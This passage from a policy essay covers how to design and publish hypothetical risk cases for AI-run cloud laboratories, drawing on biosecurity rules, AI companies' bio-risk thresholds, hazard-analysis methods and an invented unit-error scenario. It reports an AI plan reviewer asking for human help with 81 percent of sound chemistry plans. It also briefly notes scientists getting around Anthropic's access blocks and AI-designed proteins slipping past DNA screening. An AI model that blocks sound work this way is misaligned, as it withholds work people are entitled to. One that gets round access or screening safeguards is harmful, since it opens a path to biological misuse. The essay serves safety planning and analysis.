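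Agencies could still provide examples in their own guidance to research institutions. They had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue it. In September 2026, NIH, the main American funder of medical research, said on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects would remain paused until it had set its own requirements.

The policy addresses AI mainly by separating design from construction. A scientist may use software to design new forms of biological agents, as long as no country, institution or person of concern is involved. The funding ban applies if a proposal includes plans to make an agent designed this way and the result would meet the definition of dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will also convene a group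 to monitor developments in AI and biology.

The policy does not mention automated laboratories, which make its dividing line hard to apply. Suppose a university uses federal money to run closed-loop experiments on a harmless microbe. One night, the AI agent proposes a modification that might meet the policy's definition. The design is only computation, but the robots will start building it in 20 minutes. If the work may meet the definition, the scientist in charge must stop it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the problem goes unrecognised, the university could lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the scientist is asleep, and the proposal that reviewers approved described only the starting microbe and the goal.

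The university could use a worked case to decide whether the agent should have to wait for approval before building anything outside preset limits. The case would need an explanation of what the rule requires in that situation, but not an estimate of how often it occurs.

### Threat scenarios inside AI companies

AI companies use very short invented cases to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it could engineer and make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

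Each threshold describes an attacker, the help the attacker gets and the outcome, but not the pathway between them. The last threshold describes an integrated system and is one of the few places where a scenario about an AI-run laboratory is part of a working safety procedure.

The CSIS paper recounts how OpenAI approached the High level in 2025. In February, the company reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. In April, it expected to cross the threshold soon. A separate study that month found that its o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High and applied stricter safeguards, which it described as a precaution.

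Anthropic's experience shows how much judgement such a decision requires. It ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and decided that a score of 80 percent would mean a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent, but the average was below 80. Outside testers found that the next major model, Claude Opus 4, gave more accurate and complete answers on some weapons-related topics, and Anthropic activated its next level of security.

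The scenario's influence is easier to trace here than with Dark Winter, because the companies wrote down the scenario, the evidence and the response. The scenario determined what they tested and how they would respond to a worrying result, but it did not provide the evidence. Neither company had shown that a novice with its model could make a weapon, though a company that waited for clear proof of uplift would probably act too late. The later novice trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift on the core laboratory tasks, but it was too small to prove that the safeguards were unnecessary.

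It is less clear what evidence would trigger the threshold about laboratory equipment. The GPT-5 run in Ginkgo's laboratory fell short of it because staff wrote the protocols and loaded the machines. A stand-in test would need a harmless organism or protein and a rule for how much staff help counts as intervention. Without that rule, a company could keep saying that the threshold is some way off even if technicians only refilled the reagents.

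These frameworks are still in use, and the companies have added to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for members of Congress updated in November 2026, notes that OpenAI published a governance framework in May covering chemical and biological risks, among others. Axios reported that when Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, it also said its most capable model did not offer protein design for general access.

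In September, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around some of its safeguards, including its regional blocks. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm. Their behaviour is better evidence about how weak the access controls are than about the attackers in the threshold scenarios.

### What exists for automated laboratories

Most of the measures specific to automated laboratories are still proposals. Batalis suggested that staff review customers' experiments, RAND researchers proposed a security consortium in 2024, and Smith, Hanke and colleagues proposed security tiers that would require stricter customer checks at more capable laboratories. Each measure would start as voluntary or need somebody to adopt it. RAND's model was a consortium that DNA manufacturers formed in 2009, long before federal funding rules required anyone to buy from companies that screen orders.

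RAND's August 2026 roadmap covers AI-enabled biological weapons more broadly. Its lead author, Guerra, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. She was particularly concerned about open-source biological tools and data, since pharmaceutical companies already restrict access to much of what they own. She suggested that only legitimate scientists should have access to the data most useful for causing harm. This could limit what a chem-bio AI model learns, but it would not establish which experiments a cloud laboratory should refuse.

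In *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues report on a RAND workshop on how to put such measures into practice. Participants identified what each measure depended on, how it might fail and who would be responsible for it. This is more useful to an official than another account of a pandemic because it turns a general concern into a task for a particular organisation. But there appears to be no public record that this workshop, RAND's Viral Uplift sessions or the Munich exercise led to a specific rule.

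The closest adopted rule concerns synthetic DNA. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it. On November 5, the White House issued a narrower policy. It requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers, which must check customers and the sequences they order. NIST must write the standards.

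This would catch some misuse of automated laboratories, because many biological experiments begin with an order for DNA. It would miss experiments that need no new DNA, and it does not directly bind private laboratories without federal life sciences funding. It also does not apply to the weedkiller story, which involves only chemicals.

The Congressional Research Service mentions autonomous laboratories in its November briefing but lists no rule written for them. It finds no overarching federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties apart from the Federal Select Agent Program. No federal rule appears to require a cloud laboratory to vet its customers or to review an experiment again after an AI agent changes it.

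## How should a case be designed and published?

A case's author should begin by writing down the decision the case is meant to inform and who will make it, because the decision determines which details matter. For example, if a regulator commissions a hypothetical case to help it decide whether cloud laboratories should have to review orders from AI agents, the case has to state exactly who approves an order and when, but it can leave out nearly all the chemistry.

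The author then specifies the user, the AI system, the laboratory, the kind of access and the safeguards. Nobody can check a story in which "an AI orders a chemical from a robot lab", because some systems and laboratories would allow it and others would not. What happens depends on whether the agent can submit orders or only draft them, and on what the laboratory's software does with an order before a person sees it. According to the review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), safety researchers treat the safety of self-driving laboratories as a property of how software, hardware, materials, people and procedures interact. A case that describes only the language model therefore leaves out much of what determines the outcome.

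Every premise should be labelled as documented, extrapolated or invented. A premise is documented if a reader can check a source for it, extrapolated if it extends a source to cover something new, and invented if the author made it up for the story. For example, the agent that Liu and colleagues tested did not prepare any reactions, so a case in which an agent orders new reactions under similar limits relies on extrapolation. The labels make it harder to mistake a vivid story for evidence, and they help critics see where to start.

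The case should also include someone who attempts the same task without AI. Otherwise, readers cannot separate the AI's contribution from the laboratory's, and may blame the AI for a weakness that any customer could have exposed.

A case should also include a legitimate customer who makes the same request, because a safeguard that stops every dangerous order may also stop most of the harmless ones. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *ChemTriage*, which tested AI systems that review chemistry plans before a laboratory runs them. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for human help with 85 percent of the plans that lacked a vital fact. That would look careful in a test that used only faulty plans, but the model also asked for help with 81 percent of the plans that had nothing wrong with them.

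Changing one factor at a time lets the author identify what caused a difference. Zhang and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 34 published syntheses, 102 in all. The plan stayed the same, but one laboratory record either supported it, omitted a vital fact or contradicted it. The right responses were, respectively, to approve the plan, ask a person about it and reject it. In a follow-up with different wordings and units, about 11 percent of the plans received inconsistent answers when the same system reviewed them three times. An author who tries a case on real software should therefore run each version more than once.

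The case also needs branches in which the attempt fails or someone catches it, partly because stories tend to make plans look too reliable. The reason for a failure also matters, because if an order fails when the laboratory has run out of an ingredient, no safeguard has worked and the next order may succeed.

The author should say beforehand what observation would refute the case. Otherwise, a defender can always rescue it by adding another detail. For example, a case in which a large order goes unnoticed would be refuted if staff see the total quantity before any run starts. A condition like "AI turns out to be safe" is useless because nobody would know when they had observed it.

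Finally, the case needs a date for revision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a premise about what agents cannot do may be out of date within months. The author could also name events that would prompt an earlier revision, such as a new kind of access at a major cloud laboratory.

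### Deciding which premises are plausible

A case can include unlikely events, but readers need some reason to think the events could happen. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), Wiek and colleagues call a scenario sufficiently plausible if it has enough evidence behind it to be considered "occurrable". They distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability, and illustrate their approach with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

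An author could ask whether each premise has been observed in a cloud laboratory, in another kind of laboratory or in a demonstration, or is only theoretical. Consistency needs a separate check, because two premises can each be plausible but incompatible. For example, a laboratory with no night staff could not have a technician inspect every product within an hour.

It is unclear how sharply anyone can separate plausibility from probability. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* surveys the history of both terms and argues that planners should stop treating them as alternatives. Schmidt-Scheele (2020) notes in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* that plausibility is widely used in scenario planning, but that earlier research had not explored its foundations. Two reviewers who call a case plausible may therefore mean different things. The case's author can reduce this confusion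 by publishing the evidence for each premise instead of a single verdict on the whole story.

Some premises have no supporting data, such as how often staff question an unusually large order. Structured expert elicitation is a way to ask specialists about these without letting the most senior or confident person settle the answer. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, see the group's anonymized answers and reasons, and then answer again.

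An author might ask ten people who run automated laboratories, "Of 100 orders for a thousand times the customer's usual amount, how many would your staff question before the run?" Each would give a best guess, along with the lowest and highest figures they find believable. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method in which the organisers also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts who do well on them.

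Expert elicitation has a weakness in such a small industry, because the experts may have worked at the same few companies and picked up the same mistaken beliefs. The author should publish the full range of answers and label the premise "extrapolated", even if the experts agree closely.

### Finding unsafe actions

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. It suits AI-run laboratories because accidents can happen there even when every part works as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives STPA's coverage of such accidents as its main difference from older methods, which look for components that fail. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" in self-driving laboratories, where an AI system writes a command that is correct in form but physically dangerous, and the software accepts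 it without malfunctioning.

In the first of the four steps in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that would cause a loss in the worst conditions. For example, "the laboratory holds more of a dangerous product than its storage can handle" is a hazard, and "the agent makes a unit error" is one possible cause of it. Wording the hazard this way also covers causes that the case's author may not have thought of, such as duplicate orders and mislabelled stock.

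The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems, notes that a controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. In a cloud laboratory, a chemist instructs an agent, the agent instructs the ordering software, and the software instructs the machines. Feedback should travel the other way. If no arrow shows the total quantity being reported back to the chemist, the analysts have found a possible problem.

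Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, meaning instructions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen. The table applies them to a reviewer who can place an order on hold:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The reviewer does not hold an order that is too large for the laboratory's storage |
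| The controller takes it | The reviewer holds an order while the machines are running, which leaves an unstable mixture standing |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reviewer holds the order after the machines have made most of the product |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The hold expires after a day, although the customer has not replied |

A full description of an unsafe action names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. An author who includes all five has to be specific, because an action such as holding an order is usually safe and becomes dangerous only in certain circumstances. In the last step, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur, and the answers can be used as branches in a case.

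STPA does not estimate how likely any of these branches is. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and tell analysts not to drop an unsafe action just because a safeguard already exists. The method is therefore useful for finding branches but offers little help in choosing between them. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, recommends starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for solutions, and adding detail only if none is found, which at least keeps the number of scenarios manageable.

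*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends STPA for risks that arise from interactions in complex systems. It classifies chemical and biological risk differently, as intentional and following a direct path from misuse to harm. This classification fits an attacker with a plan reasonably well, but it leaves out a chemist whose order goes wrong because of several ordinary decisions about software. An author who started from it would probably not think of the chemist's case.

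### Choosing among 81 combinations

Authors tend to write the first version of a case that comes to mind. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, makes them consider the alternatives by listing the main factors and the values each could take. Four factors with three values each might describe how a cloud laboratory handles an order:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
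| People who read orders | Read every order / read only orders that the quantity check flags / read none |
| Limit on total quantity | Software blocks large orders / software flags them for a person / no limit |
| Staff during the run | On site / on call / nobody |
| Product | Stays at the laboratory / leaves after a technician inspects it / leaves automatically |

The number of combinations is

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

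which is too many to write up. Analysts reduce it by checking whether each pair of values can occur together. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, so this takes 54 quick judgements. The saving grows with the number of factors. Seven factors with three values each give 2,187 combinations but only 189 pairs of values.

In this example, the value "people read only flagged orders" requires software that flags orders. It therefore contradicts both software that blocks large orders outright and a laboratory that has no limit. Flagging orders for a person also contradicts having nobody read orders. Each of these three contradictions rules out nine combinations, which leaves 54. A technician cannot inspect a product if nobody is there, which rules out six more.

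The remaining 48 combinations are all logically possible, but some are better supported by evidence than others. Unattended laboratories are still hard to justify, so the author might set aside the 12 combinations without staff and work with the other 36. The author should keep those 12 on file, because better machines could make them realistic by the revision date.

An author can explore the range of outcomes by picking a few of the 36 cases that differ in as many factors as possible. To find out what a safeguard does, they should pick pairs that differ only in that safeguard. In the table, however, none of the three settings for the quantity limit is compatible with all three levels of human review. An author who compares full review, review of flagged orders only, and no review therefore has to change the limit along the way, and cannot attribute the results to review alone.

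The method can miss a conflict among three values if every pair of them is compatible, and it cannot add a factor that the author left out.

### An invented case about a unit error

The following case is invented, although some of its premises are documented. It is meant for regulators deciding whether to require human approval of the orders that AI agents send to cloud laboratories.

A university chemist asks an AI agent to order 20 milligrams of a hazardous product for a routine study. The agent can submit orders without showing them to her. It gets the unit wrong and orders 20 grams, a thousand times what she asked for. The laboratory makes up to 1 gram in each vessel, and its ventilated storage can safely hold 2 grams of this product.

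The laboratory's customer checks find nothing wrong, and a stricter identity check would not help, because the university is genuine, the research is legitimate and nobody is lying.

During order review, software confirms that the order is complete and that the machines can carry out every instruction. No person reads it.

The quantity limit applies to each vessel. The software divides the order into 20 batches of 1 gram, each within the limit. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that checks container volumes and chemical compatibility in a simulation before a run. A volume check like this can prevent a spill, but all 20 vessels will pass it if they are properly filled.

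The machines start in the evening with a technician on call. Tobias and Wahab point out that a remote cloud laboratory is harder to observe than a traditional one, so someone who knows the experiment is less likely to step in. The chemist sees only that her order is in progress. By morning the storage cabinet contains 8 grams, and the technician who opens it falls ill.

In another branch, the technician is not exposed, and the finished product reaches the person who releases shipments. She compares the label with the order. Both list 20 grams, so she sends it to a university expecting 20 milligrams. To notice the error, she would need the chemist's original request, which the laboratory never received.

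The main premises vary a good deal in their support:

| Premise | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model's unit error can get past a check for completeness | Documented | GPT-5 made a harmless one in Ginkgo's laboratory |
| A university's agent may order new reactions without showing the order to a chemist | Extrapolated | Liu and colleagues tested an agent that ordered only measurements |
| The laboratory limits each vessel but not the total | Invented | The author would need to ask laboratories |
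| The laboratory has enough ingredients for 20 grams | Invented | Tobias and Wahab say that self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities |
| The storage can safely hold 2 grams | Invented | It would depend on the product and the building |

The last three premises are the ones to check first, because the accident does not happen without them.

In the version without AI, the chemist fills in the form herself and selects the wrong unit, and everything after that is the same. People do make such errors. In 1983, an Air Canada airliner ran out of fuel in flight because the people who calculated its fuel load had confused pounds with kilograms. The case therefore gives no reason to think agents make more unit errors than chemists. The agent's main effect is that the chemist never sees the form, which removes one chance to notice the mistake.

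Another group might order 20 grams on purpose. Its order would pass the same checks and overload the same cabinet, so the danger to the laboratory's staff comes from the total quantity, whether or not anyone has made a mistake. An author who wrote only about the mistaken order could easily recommend better error detection, which would not catch the intentional one.

Changing the degree of human review, and then the limit, gives four versions:

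| People who read orders | Limit on the total | The mistaken order | The genuine order for 20 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Runs until something interrupts it | Runs until something interrupts it |
| Read every order | None | Stops if the reader questions the amount | May run, since the customer confirms the amount |
| Read only flagged orders | Flagged above 2 grams | Goes to a person, who asks the chemist | Goes to a person, who can schedule it in smaller lots |
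| None | Blocked above 2 grams | Does not run | Does not run |

The two versions without a limit differ only in human review, so they make a fair comparison. Review helps with the mistaken order if the reviewer questions the amount, but nothing in the order would prompt that, because the agent used the wrong figure throughout. The regulator could ask experts how often a reviewer would notice the mistake, or test it with a harmless product. The version with flagged orders changes both the review and the limit, so its better result does not show that reviewing fewer orders is safer.

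An AI reviewer could replace the human reviewer in some of these versions. When Zhang and colleagues asked two models to check quantities in isolation, the models were right 94 and 98 percent of the time. Two review systems each reviewed whole plans 72 times and never approved a quantity that contradicted the laboratory's records. This is encouraging, but such a check would help here only if the records included the correct amount or a limit on the total.

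Their results also suggest a less obvious branch for the unit-error case, in which a reviewer catches the mistake but the machines still run the order. In one example, the lead reviewer on a committee of AI reviewers recommended rejecting a plan, but the rule for combining opinions returned an approval. When the researchers replayed the decision, the rule returned an approval whatever the lead reviewer recommended.

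The order could also fail for more ordinary reasons. Someone in the university's finance office might ask why 20 batches cost so much. An ingredient might run out after the fourth batch, but by then the cabinet would already contain 4 grams, twice what it can safely hold.

A willing laboratory could test the case by accepting an order that contains the same thousandfold error but is for a harmless product. If a person or the software stops the order because of its size before the first batch, the case is wrong about that laboratory. The author might plan to revise the case in June 2027, or earlier if cloud laboratories start to limit total quantities.

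If the invented premises hold in real laboratories, the regulator could conclude that customer checks and limits on each vessel do not prevent this accident. Human approval would be unreliable unless the person approving the order knows how much the customer wanted and how much the laboratory can store. A limit on the total would work no matter who wrote the order, which is a reason to apply it to all orders, not just those from AI agents.

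The regulator could not conclude that such accidents are common, that AI makes them more common, or that a limit is worth the inconvenience to customers who need larger amounts. The case also gives little guidance on deliberate misuse. If a reviewer asks about the quantity, an honest chemist will correct it, but an attacker would confirm the order.

### What to publish

A published case can be an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) applies the term only to true information, but an invented case can still qualify because a good one has true premises, which someone could use to cause harm.

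Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without any data. Drawing attention to something already public can also increase the risk, because someone who wants to cause harm has very many options and may not know which are promising. He points out that when defenders focus better on their greatest weaknesses, their conclusions may also be more useful to an adversary.

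*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* gives two historical examples. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Neither decision depended on technical details, so removing all such details from a case does not remove all the risk.

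The same details often make a case both more testable and more dangerous. The claim that some laboratory somewhere has no limit on total quantity is almost impossible to refute, because nobody can check every laboratory. If the author names the laboratory and its software version, a critic could check the claim in an afternoon, but anyone else could find the weakness just as quickly. Labels have a similar drawback, because a reader who sees "documented" beside a step in a case about an attacker learns that the step is known to work.

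The unit-error case mostly avoids this conflict. The regulator needs to know about limits and approvals, while someone who wanted to make the product would need its name and a procedure. The author can leave those out without weakening the argument. Leaving out such details works well whenever the decision depends on how an organisation behaves and not on the science. Thomas advises adding detail only when a broad scenario yields no solution, which is useful here too, although his reasons are about engineering.

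Readers can't check a case that is described too abstractly. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues found that AI-designed proteins could get past some DNA screening. The journal *Science* rejected their first manuscript because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

Their solution was to restrict access to part of the work. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered access system for the data and methods, which the company set up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* explains that this non-profit, rather than the researchers, decides who has a legitimate need for the material. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called it the first use of such a model in a scientific publication.

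A hypothetical case could do the same with a restricted annex. The public version would contain the decision, the safeguards, the general pathway and the observation that would refute it. The annex would contain the names of laboratories, the technical premises and their sources. The public version could also list who had checked each premise in the annex.

Outsiders could also review the case before publication, or even before the author writes it. Horvitz's team spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity experts how to share its findings safely. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that scientists need early advice, which current incentives discourage them from seeking. It also advises caution about citing hazards that are already public, and deliberately omits some citations. This conflicts with the rule that a documented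 premise needs a source, so references for the most sensitive premises belong in the annex.

If a case reveals a weakness at a real laboratory, the laboratory should hear about it first. For tests in which people try to defeat an AI model's safeguards, EBRC similarly recommended that nobody circulate the results widely until developers have had enough time to fix the tested model and any others likely to share the problem. It also recognised that some weaknesses are hard to fix, and those need a separate decision about disclosure.

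### The objection to secrecy

Secrecy prevents criticism, and hypothetical cases need criticism more than most research does because no experiment supports them. An organisation that wants money or new powers could put its weakest premises in an unpublished annex and tell the public that experts have checked them. EBRC reports that many academics raised a related objection when Google DeepMind released its protein model AlphaFold 3 only through a controlled online service, which they thought prevented adequate peer review. EBRC adds that the company later released code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the model itself.

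Secrecy can also make people less safe. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that secrecy can hamper prevention and emergency response, and that well-meaning people who do not know about a danger are more likely to cause an accident. A laboratory manager who never hears about the unit-error case will not think to limit total quantities. Clumsy secrecy may also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

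Arguably, few cases need much secrecy. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* argues that openness probably improves defences for most biological research, but that a smaller, riskier part needs managed access. Most cases about accidents, billing errors and unclear responsibilities belong with the open research. Case writers should have to justify each omission, because readers can't tell whether an unexplained gap hides a hazard or a bad argument.

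Restricted access still allows some criticism. Readers of the public version can dispute the logic, suggest a missing branch or point out that the baseline is unfair, and people with access to the restricted annex can check the rest. This is weaker than open review, because whoever controls the annex chooses the critics and may choose people who already agree. An organisation could reduce this problem by giving full access to at least one known sceptic and promising beforehand to publish the sceptic's verdict with only the hazardous details removed.
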